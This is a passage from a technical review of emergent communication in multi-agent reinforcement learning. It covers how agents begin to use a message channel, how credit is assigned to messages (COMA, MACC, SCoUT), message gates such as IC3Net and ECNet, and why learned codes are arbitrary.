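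Eccles and colleagues point out that if a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, a listener should ignore any message policy close enough to random. Communication can also fail to emerge in models of evolving signals. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms describes populations that may evolve to send no information when the states of the world have unequal probabilities, and this becomes more likely as the probabilities diverge. Jaeger (2008) proved that in a related class of games, where signal costs and event probabilities are both unequal, a non-negligible set of starting points leads to suboptimal outcomes.

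The threshold disappears if the listener can adjust its action a little at a time. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a Q-learning sender that sees a number between 0 and 1 and a receiver that answers with its best estimate of that number. Both get higher payoffs when the estimate is closer. If the sender happens to favor one symbol slightly for high numbers, the receiver's estimate after that symbol rises slightly. This improves the payoff, so the sender uses the symbol more often for high numbers, and the agents stop babbling without outside help.

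In 1,000 simulations with 21 possible numbers, all starting from babbling, the pairs always achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from communication. They never achieved all of it because the sender kept exploring, which led the receiver to move its estimates towards the middle. The sender learned to exaggerate to compensate, and numbers near the ends of the range came to share symbols.

This is encouraging for tasks with smooth payoffs, but Calvano and colleagues assume a receiver that knows the sender's current policy and always responds optimally. That assumption removes half of the joint exploration problem, and it does not hold when two networks learn together.

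### How an entropy bonus makes it worse

Eccles and colleagues note that the entropy bonus on messages in the combined loss pushes the speaker towards random messages, which a listener should ignore.

How much harm it does depends on what the listener is doing. Take the balanced one-bit game again, but with sampled symbols. The speaker sends the matching symbol with probability sigmoid(u), and the listener copies what it receives with probability sigmoid(w). Near zero, J is about 1/2 + uw/8. An entropy bonus of weight λ on both choices works like weight decay, and u + w grows at rate

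1/8 − λ/4

Lowe and colleagues used a bonus weight of λ = 0.01, which lowers the rate only from 0.125 to 0.1225. The weight would have to exceed 0.5 to prevent the agents from learning to use the channel.

In the 70% game, with a listener that always answers 1, the average gradient from the reward is zero. Only the entropy bonus then pushes the speaker in a consistent direction, and any positive λ moves its messages back towards random. A speaker that had reached 65% accuracy by chance would lose that accuracy. Removing the bonus isn't an easy fix, since a speaker that sends the same symbol every time is as uninformative as one that sends symbols at random. Eccles and colleagues also say that entropy bonuses on the channel are often crucial for exploration.

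### Pushing one agent to go first

Eccles and colleagues address this by giving each agent a reason to use the channel even before its partner starts using it. They take positive signalling and positive listening, which are normally measured in a trained team, and add a training loss for each.

The signalling loss is based on the mutual information between the speaker's message m and its history x:

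I(m, x) = H(φ̄) − H(φ | x)

Here φ̄ is the speaker's average message distribution over all situations, and φ is its distribution after a particular history. A speaker that always sends the same symbol scores zero because both entropies are zero. A random speaker also scores zero because the entropies are equal. The score is highest when the speaker uses all its symbols equally often overall but only one in any given situation.

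Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions, so the loss aims for a moderate entropy in each situation instead:

L_signal = −λ H(φ̄) + (H(φ | x) − H_target)²

averaged over histories. The target is usually about half the maximum possible entropy. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) explains why very low entropy causes trouble. To change its favorite symbol for some situation, a speaker has to pass through a point where the old and new favorites are equally likely, and there the entropy is at least log 2. A loss that punishes this much entropy locks the speaker into its first choices. Half the maximum is at least log 2 whenever the channel has four or more symbols, so with a vocabulary of that size the speaker can still revise its code.

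The listening loss rewards the listener for acting differently because of the messages:

L_listen = −Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|, summed over actions

where x′ is the listener's history with the messages removed. To estimate π̄, Eccles and colleagues run the listener's own network with zeros in place of the messages and train that output to predict what the listener does on average. This avoids the problem with silencing a finished team, because the network has learned what to do with zeros.

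In the one-bit game with sampled symbols, the listening loss pushes w away from zero with a force that doesn't depend on u. The speaker's gradient is w/8, so once w is nonzero the speaker can begin to learn, even though its messages are still random. Similarly, the signalling loss pushes u away from zero, which lets the listener begin to learn. Neither loss specifies a useful code. Eccles and colleagues warn that most ways of reacting to messages hurt performance, and that much of what a speaker could signal is irrelevant to the task. They want the losses only to get the agents using the channel, after which the reward can improve the protocol.

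They tested this in two games, with 50 runs per setting. In the digit game, the speaker sees one handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener sees another digit and names the sum. Both learn with REINFORCE and get a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In *Treasure Hunt*, one agent can easily find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can never reach it. The other can reach it but would have to search the tunnels one by one. Both are actor-critic agents with separate outputs for actions, messages and value, and each sends one of five symbols at every step of a 500-step episode.

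A digit run counts as good if its final reward exceeds 0.2, where guessing earns 0.1. A *Treasure Hunt* run counts as good if its reward exceeds 13, the highest that any of 50 pairs achieved without communication.

| Added losses | Digit sum: good runs | *Treasure Hunt*: good runs | *Treasure Hunt*: reward in good runs | *Treasure Hunt*: reward in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 14.67 | 12.45 |
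| Listening | 88% | 64% | 14.95 | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.69 | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.41 | 15.14 |

Each loss on its own mostly changes how often agents start to communicate. In *Treasure Hunt*, the pairs that succeeded without either loss scored about the same as the pairs that succeeded with the signalling loss. With both losses, the successful pairs also scored higher.

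The order of events in the digit game also supports the explanation. Eccles and colleagues regularly computed how much reward each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, given its partner's current behavior. With no added loss, both possible gains stayed low. With the listening loss, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the signalling loss, the listener's rose first.

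The 70% threshold doesn't explain why every unassisted digit run failed, because a listener that sees one digit has ten about equally likely answers and gains little by settling on one of them instead of using a weak message. But with 20 symbols and 19 possible answers, a speaker and listener acting at random seldom produce a combination worth reinforcing, and if the listener drifts towards a fixed answer for each digit, the speaker gets very little gradient. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) similarly found that learning from feedback about success worked in simulated populations only if the number of meanings was small enough.

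### Where the losses stop helping

Many *Treasure Hunt* pairs started to communicate but settled on a poor protocol. In the median run with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and spent the rest of the episode reporting whether it held treasure. When the finder sent the symbol for treasure, the treasure was there about 75% of the time. The collector had to search the other three tunnels without help. In the best run, the symbols distinguished left tunnels from right tunnels, but did not reliably identify individual tunnels.

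The collectors did respond to these codes. When the experimenters replaced the finder's messages with the symbol most closely associated with one tunnel, the median run's collector reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 steps with the original messages. So the losses had got the agents to start using the channel. Moving to a better protocol is a second joint exploration problem, like the one a pair faces after settling on colour in colour-digit MNIST.

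### Rewarding the speaker for influence

A different remedy is to pay speakers for changing what listeners do. Jaques and colleagues add a social influence reward to the speaker's task reward:

c = Σ KL[ p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) ], summed over listeners

KL measures how much the two action distributions differ, so c is the CIC of the message actually sent in situation s, rather than an average over possible messages. The speaker's message policy learns from αe + βc, where e is the environment reward, while action policies learn from e alone.

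Jaques and colleagues tried this in two apple-gathering games. In *Cleanup*, agents have to keep a river clean for apples to grow, and in *Harvest*, they can exhaust the supply by picking too many. Each agent has its own reward. In both games, agents whose messages were trained with the influence reward learned faster, and for most of training they collected significantly more apples as a group than agents whose messages were trained only on environmental reward. The best setting in *Cleanup* was α = 0, where messages were trained on the influence reward alone.

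Eccles and colleagues also tried the influence reward, but it produced 0 good runs out of 50 in the digit game and no significant improvement in *Treasure Hunt*. They explain that, for a fixed listener, the most influential message doesn't depend on what the speaker sees, which is true well beyond their games. For example, the listener from the CIC example picks 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.4 depending on the symbol. The speaker earns an influence reward of 0.092 for sending symbol 1 and 0.081 for symbol 0, so it does best by always sending symbol 1, and the listener can't learn anything from a constant message. If the listener ignores the channel, every message earns zero influence reward, so the speaker is no better off than with task reward alone.

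Jaques and colleagues argue that influence should still lead to useful messages, because a listener trained on its own reward will respond only to messages that help it. Their evidence fits this: agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. But the argument applies to a listener that has already learned which messages to rely on, and doesn't explain how an unresponsive listener starts to respond.

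The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the results. The apple games let agents interact repeatedly and watch one another move. Jaques and colleagues also report each method at its best settings over five random seeds, while Eccles and colleagues used 50 runs. The influence reward can strengthen a response that already exists, but the digit game shows it can't be relied on to create one.

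*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) raises the same concern about intrinsic rewards, noting that an agent receives the influence reward whether or not anyone benefits. It instead has each agent maximise control over its own future states. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the risk remains, because agents seeking control could earn such rewards by exchanging arbitrary messages without doing anything useful together.

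### Recent evidence and other ways to start

Some teams start communicating without a signalling or listening loss. The foraging agents of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues had neither, and they succeeded in more than 95% of episodes. By contrast, the baseline agents in *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020) couldn't learn a useful code even for a simple game in which a speaker tells a listener which of two paths holds a flag. To fix this, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky added a signalling loss that trains the speaker to send symbols from which a decoder can reconstruct what the speaker saw.

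The clearest recent test comes from Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, who compared learned messages with a code they wrote themselves. Two simulated robot arms hold a bar, and only one arm can observe the target, which takes one of four values. The speaker may send two bits per decision, exactly enough to name the value. The learned channel passes the listener's gradients back to the speaker, as DIAL does. These are the average success rates over 25 seeds:

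| Messages | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.494 |
| Learned from scratch | 0.562 |
| Learned, starting with a listener trained on the hand-written code | 0.857 |
| Hand-written code | 0.936 |

The difference between the learned channel and silence could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The hand-written code used the same two bits, so the channel was wide enough. When Chauhan and Bera gave the learning pair a listener that already understood a code, success rose to 0.857, so the network could represent a good protocol and keep using it. But the agents could not reliably find one. Passing gradients through the channel helps a lot in the small games from 2016, but this result shows that it doesn't remove the joint exploration problem.

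In a second task, a flying robot that could see the goal had to direct a vehicle on the ground. The team with a learned channel succeeded 98% of the time, while the silent team never succeeded and the best hand-written strategy without messages succeeded about 24% of the time. The contrast with the arms fits the threshold argument, since the arms had a much better strategy available without messages, but the two tasks also differ in the robots' bodies and physics.

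Eccles and colleagues' losses slightly reduced success in this easier task, from 0.983 to 0.931. In the harder task, Chauhan and Bera tested only the two methods that had beaten their own channel in the easier one, so they did not test the losses where starting was difficult. RIAL, one of those two methods, scored 0.691 in the harder task, which was better than silence but still far below the hand-written code.

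Other remedies take the first step away from the reward altogether. In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent learns to send messages from which, together with everyone else's, it could reconstruct its own observation:

J_message = log P(x | all messages) − KL[ Q(m | x) ‖ P(m) ]

where x is the agent's observation, Q is its message distribution and P(m) is a fixed prior, uniform in the experiments. No gradient from the action loss reaches the message module. The speaker therefore becomes informative even while every listener ignores it, and even if it gains nothing by helping them. In tests where agents had different rewards, this beat agents that treated messages as ordinary actions. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) also developed a shared code without a common reward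 or gradients between agents, although the result tended to reflect one agent's way of seeing more than the other's.

*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to search for a protocol. The model receives the current protocol and the results of a decoder that tests what the messages reveal. It then identifies what information is missing and proposes a revision. The agents no longer have to find a code together by chance, but the protocol is again designed for them.

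## How is credit for a result assigned to a message?

Agents that have begun to use a channel still have to learn which of their messages helped. This is hard to learn from a single team reward, because a message has no effect until another agent reads it and acts on it, and by then the rest of the team has also sent messages and acted. If ten agents each choose an action and a message at each of 80 steps, they make 1,600 choices in an episode, and the return is a single number for all of them.

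That score also goes out of date, because the value of a message depends on listeners who are still learning. In the earlier one-bit example, a speaker that saw s = 1 could gain only 0.1 by sending symbol 1 instead of symbol 0. If the listener later answers 1 with probability 0.9 after symbol 1 and 0.2 after symbol 0, the gain is 0.7. If the listener then switches to the opposite code, the gain becomes a loss. Researchers call this non-stationarity because the environment has changed from the speaker's side, although the rules of the game are the same.

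### How a useless message gets reinforced

Suppose the one-bit game has two speakers, A and B. A sees the bit and sends the right symbol 60% of the time. B doesn't see the bit and sends X or Y at random. The listener copies A and ignores B. The team wins 60% of rounds, so a good critic predicts 0.6, and both speakers receive the same advantage, +0.4 after a win and −0.6 after a loss.

If the speaker had probability p of sending a symbol, the score-function update multiplies that advantage by 1 − p when it sent that symbol and by −p when it sent the other one. The table shows the resulting update to A's tendency to send the right symbol and to B's tendency to send X in five possible rounds.

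| Round | A sends | B sends | Advantage | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right symbol | X | +0.4 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| 2 | Right symbol | X | +0.4 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| 3 | Right symbol | Y | +0.4 | +0.16 | −0.20 |
| 4 | Wrong symbol | Y | −0.6 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| 5 | Wrong symbol | Y | −0.6 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| Total | | | | +1.20 | +0.80 |

Over these rounds, training reinforces B's meaningless X two-thirds as strongly as A's useful symbol. B's pushes average zero in the long run, but their standard deviation in a single round is about 0.24, as large as A's average push. Averaging over 100 rounds cuts that to 0.024, so a large batch solves the problem in a game this small.

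A's update is noisier in larger teams because it also depends on other agents' luck. Suppose ten pairs play separate one-bit games at 60% accuracy, and everyone receives the total score. The average push on A is still 0.24, but its standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.73, so a single round gives very little information about whether A sent the right symbol.

### Comparing with what else the agent could have done

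One remedy is to compare the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had chosen differently. An older technique, difference rewards, takes the team's actual reward and subtracts the reward it would have received if that agent had taken a default action. This normally requires running the simulator again for each agent, and someone has to choose the default.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the extra simulations with a critic. Their method, COMA, trains a central critic Q(s, a), which predicts the return from the state s and the actions of all agents, a. The advantage for agent i is

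A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′ | h_i) Q(s, (a′, a_others)), summed over agent i's possible actions a′

The second term is the average prediction over the actions agent i might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Anything the other agents contributed independently appears in both terms and cancels. The second term doesn't depend on the action agent i actually took, so, like an ordinary baseline, it can be subtracted without changing the expected gradient.

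In the two-speaker game, this rule gives B's messages an advantage of exactly zero in every round, because the team does equally well after X and Y. A's pushes don't change. In the ten-pair game, the other nine results cancel, and the standard deviation of A's push falls back to 0.10. This assumes the critic is accurate, but it has to learn from the same noisy rewards.

COMA's experiments had no messages, but they isolate the effect of the baseline well. In four StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs per method, Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a version that used an ordinary state value, V(s), as the baseline. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% for the other version. The gain was moderate, at four to ten percentage points, and appeared in every battle.

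A COMA-style critic could take messages as additional inputs and learn their value, but part of what it learned would become outdated whenever a listener's policy changed, a difficulty that doesn't arise with actions.

### Computing a message's value from the listeners

The 2020 method of Vanneste and colleagues, mentioned earlier and called multi-agent counterfactual communication (MACC), avoids this by never training a critic on messages. The critic learns only the value of joint actions, and the listeners' current policies supply the rest:

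Q_act(s, m) = Σ Q(s′, a) π(a | o′, m), summed over the agents' joint actions a

Here m is the set of messages sent at one step, and s′ and o′ are the state and observations at the next step, when the messages arrive. A message may also change what its recipients go on to send, so the full value has a second part, discounted by γ:

Q_msg = Q_act + γ Q_relay

The second part at one step depends on message values at the next, so MACC calculates it backwards from the end of the episode. The speaker's advantage has the same form as COMA's, with messages in place of actions:

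A_i = Q_msg(s, m) − Σ φ_i(m′ | o_i) Q_msg(s, (m′, m_others)), summed over agent i's possible messages m′

Suppose s = 1 in the one-bit game, the listener answers 1 with probability 0.9 after symbol 1 and 0.2 after symbol 0, and the speaker sends symbol 1 with probability 0.7. The symbols have values of 0.9 and 0.2, and their weighted average is 0.69, so symbol 1 has an advantage of +0.21 and symbol 0 has an advantage of −0.49. When the speaker sends symbol 1, it gets the +0.21 even if the listener answers 0, which happens 10% of the time. An update based on the reward would instead punish the speaker for the listener's mistake. If the listener's policy changes, the next calculation uses the new policy.

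That removes only one source of non-stationarity. The action critic also predicts later rewards, which depend on how all the agents will act and communicate from then on. When Vanneste and colleagues reuse old episodes, they reduce this problem by drawing new messages and next actions from the current policies.

The exact sum requires a lot of computation. Three listeners with five actions each have 125 joint actions, and ten have almost 10 million. MACC has two versions that require less computation. One averages over randomly sampled joint actions. The other, agent-based sampling, takes each agent in turn, going through all of that agent's actions while sampling the other agents' actions, so the computation grows linearly with the number of agents.

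MACC can't start a protocol from nothing, because every advantage is zero while the listeners ignore the channel. Vanneste and colleagues therefore add an optional "social loss" to the action policy:

L_social = −(λ/k) Σ |π(a | o, m) − π(a | o, m with bit x flipped)|, summed over the k bits x

It pays listeners for reacting to each bit they receive, much like the listening loss of Eccles and colleagues.

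The tests used simulated agents that move towards landmarks and score better the closer they get. In the simplest game, a speaker knows the target and a listener has to reach it. In the second, two agents each know the other's target. The third has one speaker and three listeners, and in the fourth, a broker has to pass the message on. These are the average rewards over the last tenth of training, using MACC's exact version:

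| Game | MACC | MACC without social loss | COMA | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −14.1 | −14.0 | −28.2 | −25.2 |
| Two-way reference | −14.6 | −14.4 | −56.0 | −37.8 |
| Speaker and three listeners | −14.0 | −21.2 | −30.5 | −37.6 |
| Speaker, broker and listener | −23.9 | −33.7 | −33.8 | −34.2 |

The gaps are large, but each figure averages only three of five runs, with the best and worst removed, so a complete failure in one run would not be visible. COMA was also at a disadvantage in the two-way game. It had no separate message policy, so each agent had to choose among 20 combinations of five moves and four messages. The first game is a fairer comparison because the speaker only sends messages and the listener only moves, and MACC still scored far better there.

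The social loss made no difference in the two simpler games but a large difference in the two harder ones. With a broker, MACC without the social loss did no better than COMA. Better credit assignment and an incentive to listen therefore solve separate problems, and agents needed both in the harder games.

A second experiment varied the size of the team. Each agent received a 0 or a 1 and had to judge whether everyone had received the same number. A guess would be right half the time. With two agents, every version of MACC scored 0.99. With six, the exact version scored 0.98, agent-based sampling 0.90, plain sampling 0.82, and the exact version without the social loss 0.74. The approximations need less computation, but they bring back some of the noise that the exact sum removes.

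### When messages make the critic noisier

Messages can also add noise to the credit assigned to actions. If a critic's input includes messages that agents sample at random, its predictions vary with the sample, and so do the policy updates that use them. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) analyses this variance for agents whose critics exchange messages during training but whose actors never do. The agents send no messages after training, so the results apply to messages as an aid to learning and don't show how to credit a message that a teammate will act on.

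The theorem concerns two estimates of agent i's gradient. One multiplies ∇ log π_i by a centralised critic's value, Q(h, a), which depends on the histories and actions of all agents. The other multiplies it by the value from the agent's own critic, Q_i(h_i, a_i, m), which depends on that agent's history and action and the messages it receives. According to the theorem, the second estimate's variance is at least as high as the first's.

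The proof first assumes that messages represent the senders' information correctly. Averaging Q_i over the possible messages then gives Q, so the two estimates have the same mean. Their variances differ by

E[ Var(Q_i over messages, given h and a) × ‖∇ log π_i‖² ]

Neither factor can be negative, so the difference can't be negative either. For example, suppose the centralised critic gives a value of 1, and the communicating critic gives 0.5 or 1.5 depending on which of two equally likely messages arrives. The average is still 1, but the variance between messages adds 0.25‖∇ log π_i‖² to the noise.

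The theorem doesn't guarantee a large difference in variance. If a message conveys the sender's information perfectly, two messages with the same content should have the same true value, so the variances are equal. In practice, the extra noise comes from trained critics that value equivalent messages differently and from messages that arrive corrupted. A second theorem gives the same inequality for corrupted messages.

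To reduce the noise, Zhu and colleagues subtract a baseline that may depend on the received messages:

b*(h_i, m) = E[ Q_i × ‖∇ log π_i‖² ] / E[ ‖∇ log π_i‖² ], averaged over agent i's actions

This is safe here because the update is for the agent's action, not for a message.

The formula gives more weight to unlikely actions, which produce larger gradients. Suppose an agent takes the right action, worth 1, with probability 0.8 and the wrong one, worth 0, with probability 0.2. An ordinary value baseline is 0.8, so the push towards the right action is 0.04 after the agent takes it and 0.64 after the agent takes the wrong one. The optimal baseline is 0.2, which makes the push 0.16 in both cases. The average push is 0.16 with either baseline, but with the optimal one the choice of action adds no noise.

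Zhu and colleagues also add a term that pulls each actor towards the actions its communicating critic rates highly. Without this term, the critic learns from episodes played by actors that lack the critic's information. They add both parts to two methods, IPPO with communicating critics and GAAC, which combines agents' information through a graph. The next table gives the standard deviation of gradient norms across eight runs, in hundredths, on four StarCraft maps and two Traffic Junction maps, where cars must cross junctions without colliding. MAPPO has a centralised critic and no messages.

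| Map | MAPPO | IPPO with messages | IPPO with messages and both additions | GAAC | GAAC with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 2.40 | 2.14 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 1.81 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 6.28 | 0.40 |
| Traffic, medium | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| Traffic, hard | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.67 | <0.01 |

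The additions lowered the spread in every case and raised the win rate of both methods on all four StarCraft maps. In Traffic Junction, the extended GAAC had the highest success rate of any method tested. Removing either addition usually hurt performance, although on 6h_vs_8z GAAC did better with the baseline alone.

The measured spreads don't consistently follow the theorem's ordering. IPPO with messages varied less than MAPPO on three of the six maps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares single updates for the same policies and exact values, while the table compares separately trained teams. But the experiment therefore supports the remedy better than it supports the explanation.

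### Taking one message out of the mailbox

MACC replaces a message with the alternatives the speaker might have sent. *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the message and measures how much the recipient's prospects change. It is for teams of up to a hundred agents. At each step an agent chooses an action, whether to send a message, and which teammate to send it to. Each recipient combines its incoming messages into one "mailbox" vector, weighting them by how well they match its own message vector.

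For a message from agent i to agent j, the advantage of sending is

A_send = V(s′, mailbox of j) − V(s′, mailbox of j without i's message)

where V is a critic that predicts the value of the next state given what j has received. If three messages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves the other two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If j received just one message, the altered mailbox is all zeros, which is also what j sees whenever nobody writes to it. The comparison therefore avoids the unfamiliar inputs that make silencing tests misleading.

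The choice of recipient is scored by the predicted usefulness of writing to agent j minus the average over all possible recipients. The loss sums separate policy terms for acting, sending and addressing, each weighted by its own advantage. The message's content has no counterfactual score of its own.

SCoUT also sorts agents into loose groups every ten steps, favors messages within a group, and predicts values by group. Vora and colleagues tested each part in a pursuit game, where several pursuers have to surround each evader. The figures are the percentage of evaders caught:

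| Pursuers | Full method | Without counterfactual credit | Without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94 | 72 | 57 |
| 40 | 93 | 18 | 10 |
| 60 | 89 | 28 | 14 |
| 80 | 90 | 29 | 37 |
| 100 | 88 | 58 | 41 |

Message-level credit matters far more here than the choice of baseline did in COMA's small battles, which is consistent with the ten-pair calculation. Grouping matters at least as much in most rows, so credit alone doesn't explain the method's success. The middle column is irregular, which is a reason for caution. Each figure is an average over 20 evaluation games, which gives little indication of how much the result would change if the team were trained again.

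Removing one message at a time gives too little credit to messages that overlap. If two scouts report the same evader to the same pursuer, removing either report changes nothing, so neither scout earns any credit, even though the pursuer needs one of the reports. If one scout stops reporting, the other's report earns credit again. But scouts that share a network will tend to stop together, especially if messages are penalized. COMA and MACC also hold the other agents' choices fixed, so they have the same problem.

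Scoring a delayed message requires two comparisons. Gao and colleagues' system compares it with no message, as SCoUT does, and with the sender's current information. That information is available only during training, so agents learn to predict the score from what they can observe.

All of these methods need a central critic during training, and MACC also needs the listeners' policies. Ding and Pournaras point out in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) that agents can't construct these comparisons if they train without sharing such information. Giving each agent its own reward doesn't fully solve the problem. In their example, an agent controlling a traffic light observes a queue that won't clear, but can't tell whether the cause is its own timing, too many cars released upstream, or a blocked road ahead.

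### Gates and individual rewards

Many systems leave the message itself to the listener's gradient and add a gate, a yes-or-no choice of whether to send. The best known is IC3Net, by Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*. It extends CommNet by attaching a gate g to each hidden vector h that agent j receives:

c_j = C × Σ g_k h_k / (J − 1), summed over the other agents k

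where J is the number of agents and C is a learned matrix. Each g is 0 or 1, and REINFORCE trains the choice.

IC3Net also gives each agent its own reward instead of the team average. In the main predator–prey game, a predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey and gains 0.05 per step afterwards. Individual rewards keep other agents' results from adding noise to the credit for an agent's actions. Listeners' rewards shape the hidden vector, but the gate is trained only on the sender's reward. Because a predator in this game gains nothing when a teammate arrives, the gate is not rewarded for helping teammates.

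How often the gates opened depended on the agents' incentives, as one would expect. Singh and colleagues also let the stationary prey send messages and rewarded it for every step before a predator found it, and the prey learned to keep silent. When predators had to share the reward, they mostly sent messages before reaching the prey and stopped afterwards. The gates stayed open almost all the time when each predator's reward grew as others arrived. For fully cooperative tasks, Singh and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the gate open so that it doesn't need training.

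With its communication gate fixed, IC3Net succeeded in 89% of Traffic Junction episodes on the medium map and 72% on the hard one, compared with 54% and 50% for CommNet. The improvement can't come from learning when to communicate, so individual rewards are the likely reason. Individual rewards weren't always better, though. Without a communication channel, agents with individual rewards succeeded in 35% of episodes on the hard map, compared with 47% for agents with a common reward.

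IC3Net's best-known result, an average of 52.4 steps to finish predator–prey on a 20 × 20 grid, has been hard to reproduce. *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) reports 75.3 steps over five runs, about the same as the original paper's figure for agents with individual rewards and no channel. Communication still helped in Kaman's tests, where agents without a channel never finished within the 80 steps allowed. Kaman attributes the gap to tuning that the original paper didn't report.

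The gate's sending rate also fluctuated throughout training. Kaman attributes this to the high variance of REINFORCE and replaces the gate with a fixed rule: agents communicate when their estimates of the situation, each a set of eight probabilities, differ by more than a threshold. The success rate rose from 31% to 42% with the best of four thresholds. However, the sending rate was no steadier, with a standard deviation over training of 0.17 versus 0.15 for IC3Net. The rule also requires each agent to know its partner's latest estimate before deciding whether to communicate, which would take a message in a real team.

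### How a gate collapses

A simple calculation shows why gates tend towards always or never sending. Let p be the probability that the gate is open, Δ the amount by which sending currently raises the expected team reward, and λ the cost of a message. The average push towards opening the gate is

p(1 − p)(Δ − λ)

If sending a message carries no penalty and listeners can ignore useless ones, Δ is rarely negative, so the gate gradually opens for an agent with anything useful to send. For an agent with nothing useful to send, Δ = 0 and the gate moves only because of noise.

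*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes a game called "Secret", in which one of five agents knows which of 20 actions earns a reward and needs to tell the others just once. When trained with IC3Net, which does not penalize messages, the agent that knew the secret sent a message at 68% to 84% of its opportunities, depending on the network, while the other agents did so at 52% to 85% of theirs.

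A penalty on messages discourages this, but it applies before the messages have become useful. Suppose Δ is 0.02 early in training and λ is 0.1. With the gate open half the time, the push is −0.02, and the gate starts to close. By the time p has fallen to 0.02, listeners receive one message for every 25 they received before, so the protocol hardly improves. Even if Δ then rose to 0.5, the push towards reopening would be about 0.008, compared with 0.1 for a gate that was still half open. Vijay and colleagues call this early shutdown a typical failure, and fixed penalties caused the same problem in the T-shaped maze.

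The ECNet system penalizes agents for sending messages in half of the training episodes and tells them which kind of episode they are in. Messages can then become useful in the episodes without the penalty, while the gate learns to send fewer messages in the others. When REINFORCE trains the gate, ECNet also uses the average reward of all agents, so a sender gets credit for helping others. In Secret, the best version cut the informed agent's messages from 76 to about 6 per episode and the other agents' to none, while the receivers' average return fell only from 17.9 to 17.1.

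The results were less reliable in predator–prey. TarMAC with ECNet's Gumbel-softmax gate succeeded in 83% of episodes while sending about a quarter of the possible messages, about the same as the 81% it achieved by always sending. But none of the other eleven combinations of network, gate and message penalty exceeded 66%. In another game, where each agent holding a secret had to inform one partner, one of the six combinations sent no messages.

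Penalising messages is also an awkward way to limit them because, as *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) argues, it doesn't let a designer choose how much agents communicate. In ECNet's predator–prey results, for example, the same penalty of 0.001 led to 89 messages per episode with CommNet and 182 with TarMAC. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) instead penalises departures from a chosen budget. Training starts with the gate fixed open, then rewards agents for sending while they learn to control the gate, and adds the penalty last.

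Listeners can adapt to missing messages, so a gate may send few messages without having learned which ones matter. To test this, Vijay and colleagues trained teams whose gates opened at random. In a navigation game, ETCNet, an earlier system with a learned gate, sent 46% of messages and needed 16.5 steps. A random gate that sent 50% needed slightly more, 18.7. The choice of messages mattered much more at lower rates. ECNet needed 17.9 steps when it sent 16% of messages, while a random gate that sent 15% needed 29.4.

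## Why are learned protocols hard to read and hard for new partners to use?

Credit assignment determines which messages training reinforces, but task reward can't favor one set of symbol meanings over another. If all speakers and listeners switched to a relabelled set of symbols at once, listeners would respond as before and the team would earn the same reward. What each symbol comes to mean depends on the starting weights and chance events early in training, so another run will usually end up with a different code.

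With K symbols for K meanings, there are K! equally good codes, where K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1. The one-bit game has two, the mirror codes described earlier. Five symbols for five meanings allow 120. If all 120 were equally likely, two separately trained pairs would learn the same code only once in 120 times. When the speaker from one pair plays with the listener from the other, each symbol would have a one-in-five chance of meaning the same thing to both, so they would succeed 20% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. With 44 of the 120 codes the listener could have learned, they would never succeed.

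The count grows quickly if a symbol's meaning can depend on when the speaker sends it. Two steps with separate labellings allow 120² = 14,400 codes. For real-valued messages the number is infinite. Suppose the speaker sends a vector m and the listener's first layer multiplies it by a matrix W. If the speaker sends Am instead, where A is any invertible matrix, and the listener uses WA⁻¹, then

(WA⁻¹)(Am) = Wm

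and nothing after that layer changes. Noise narrows the choice, but if every number in the message gets the same amount of Gaussian noise, any rotation of the vector still leaves the reward unchanged. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a continuous channel as one more layer inside a single large network, and there is little reason to expect layers from two separately trained networks to be interchangeable.

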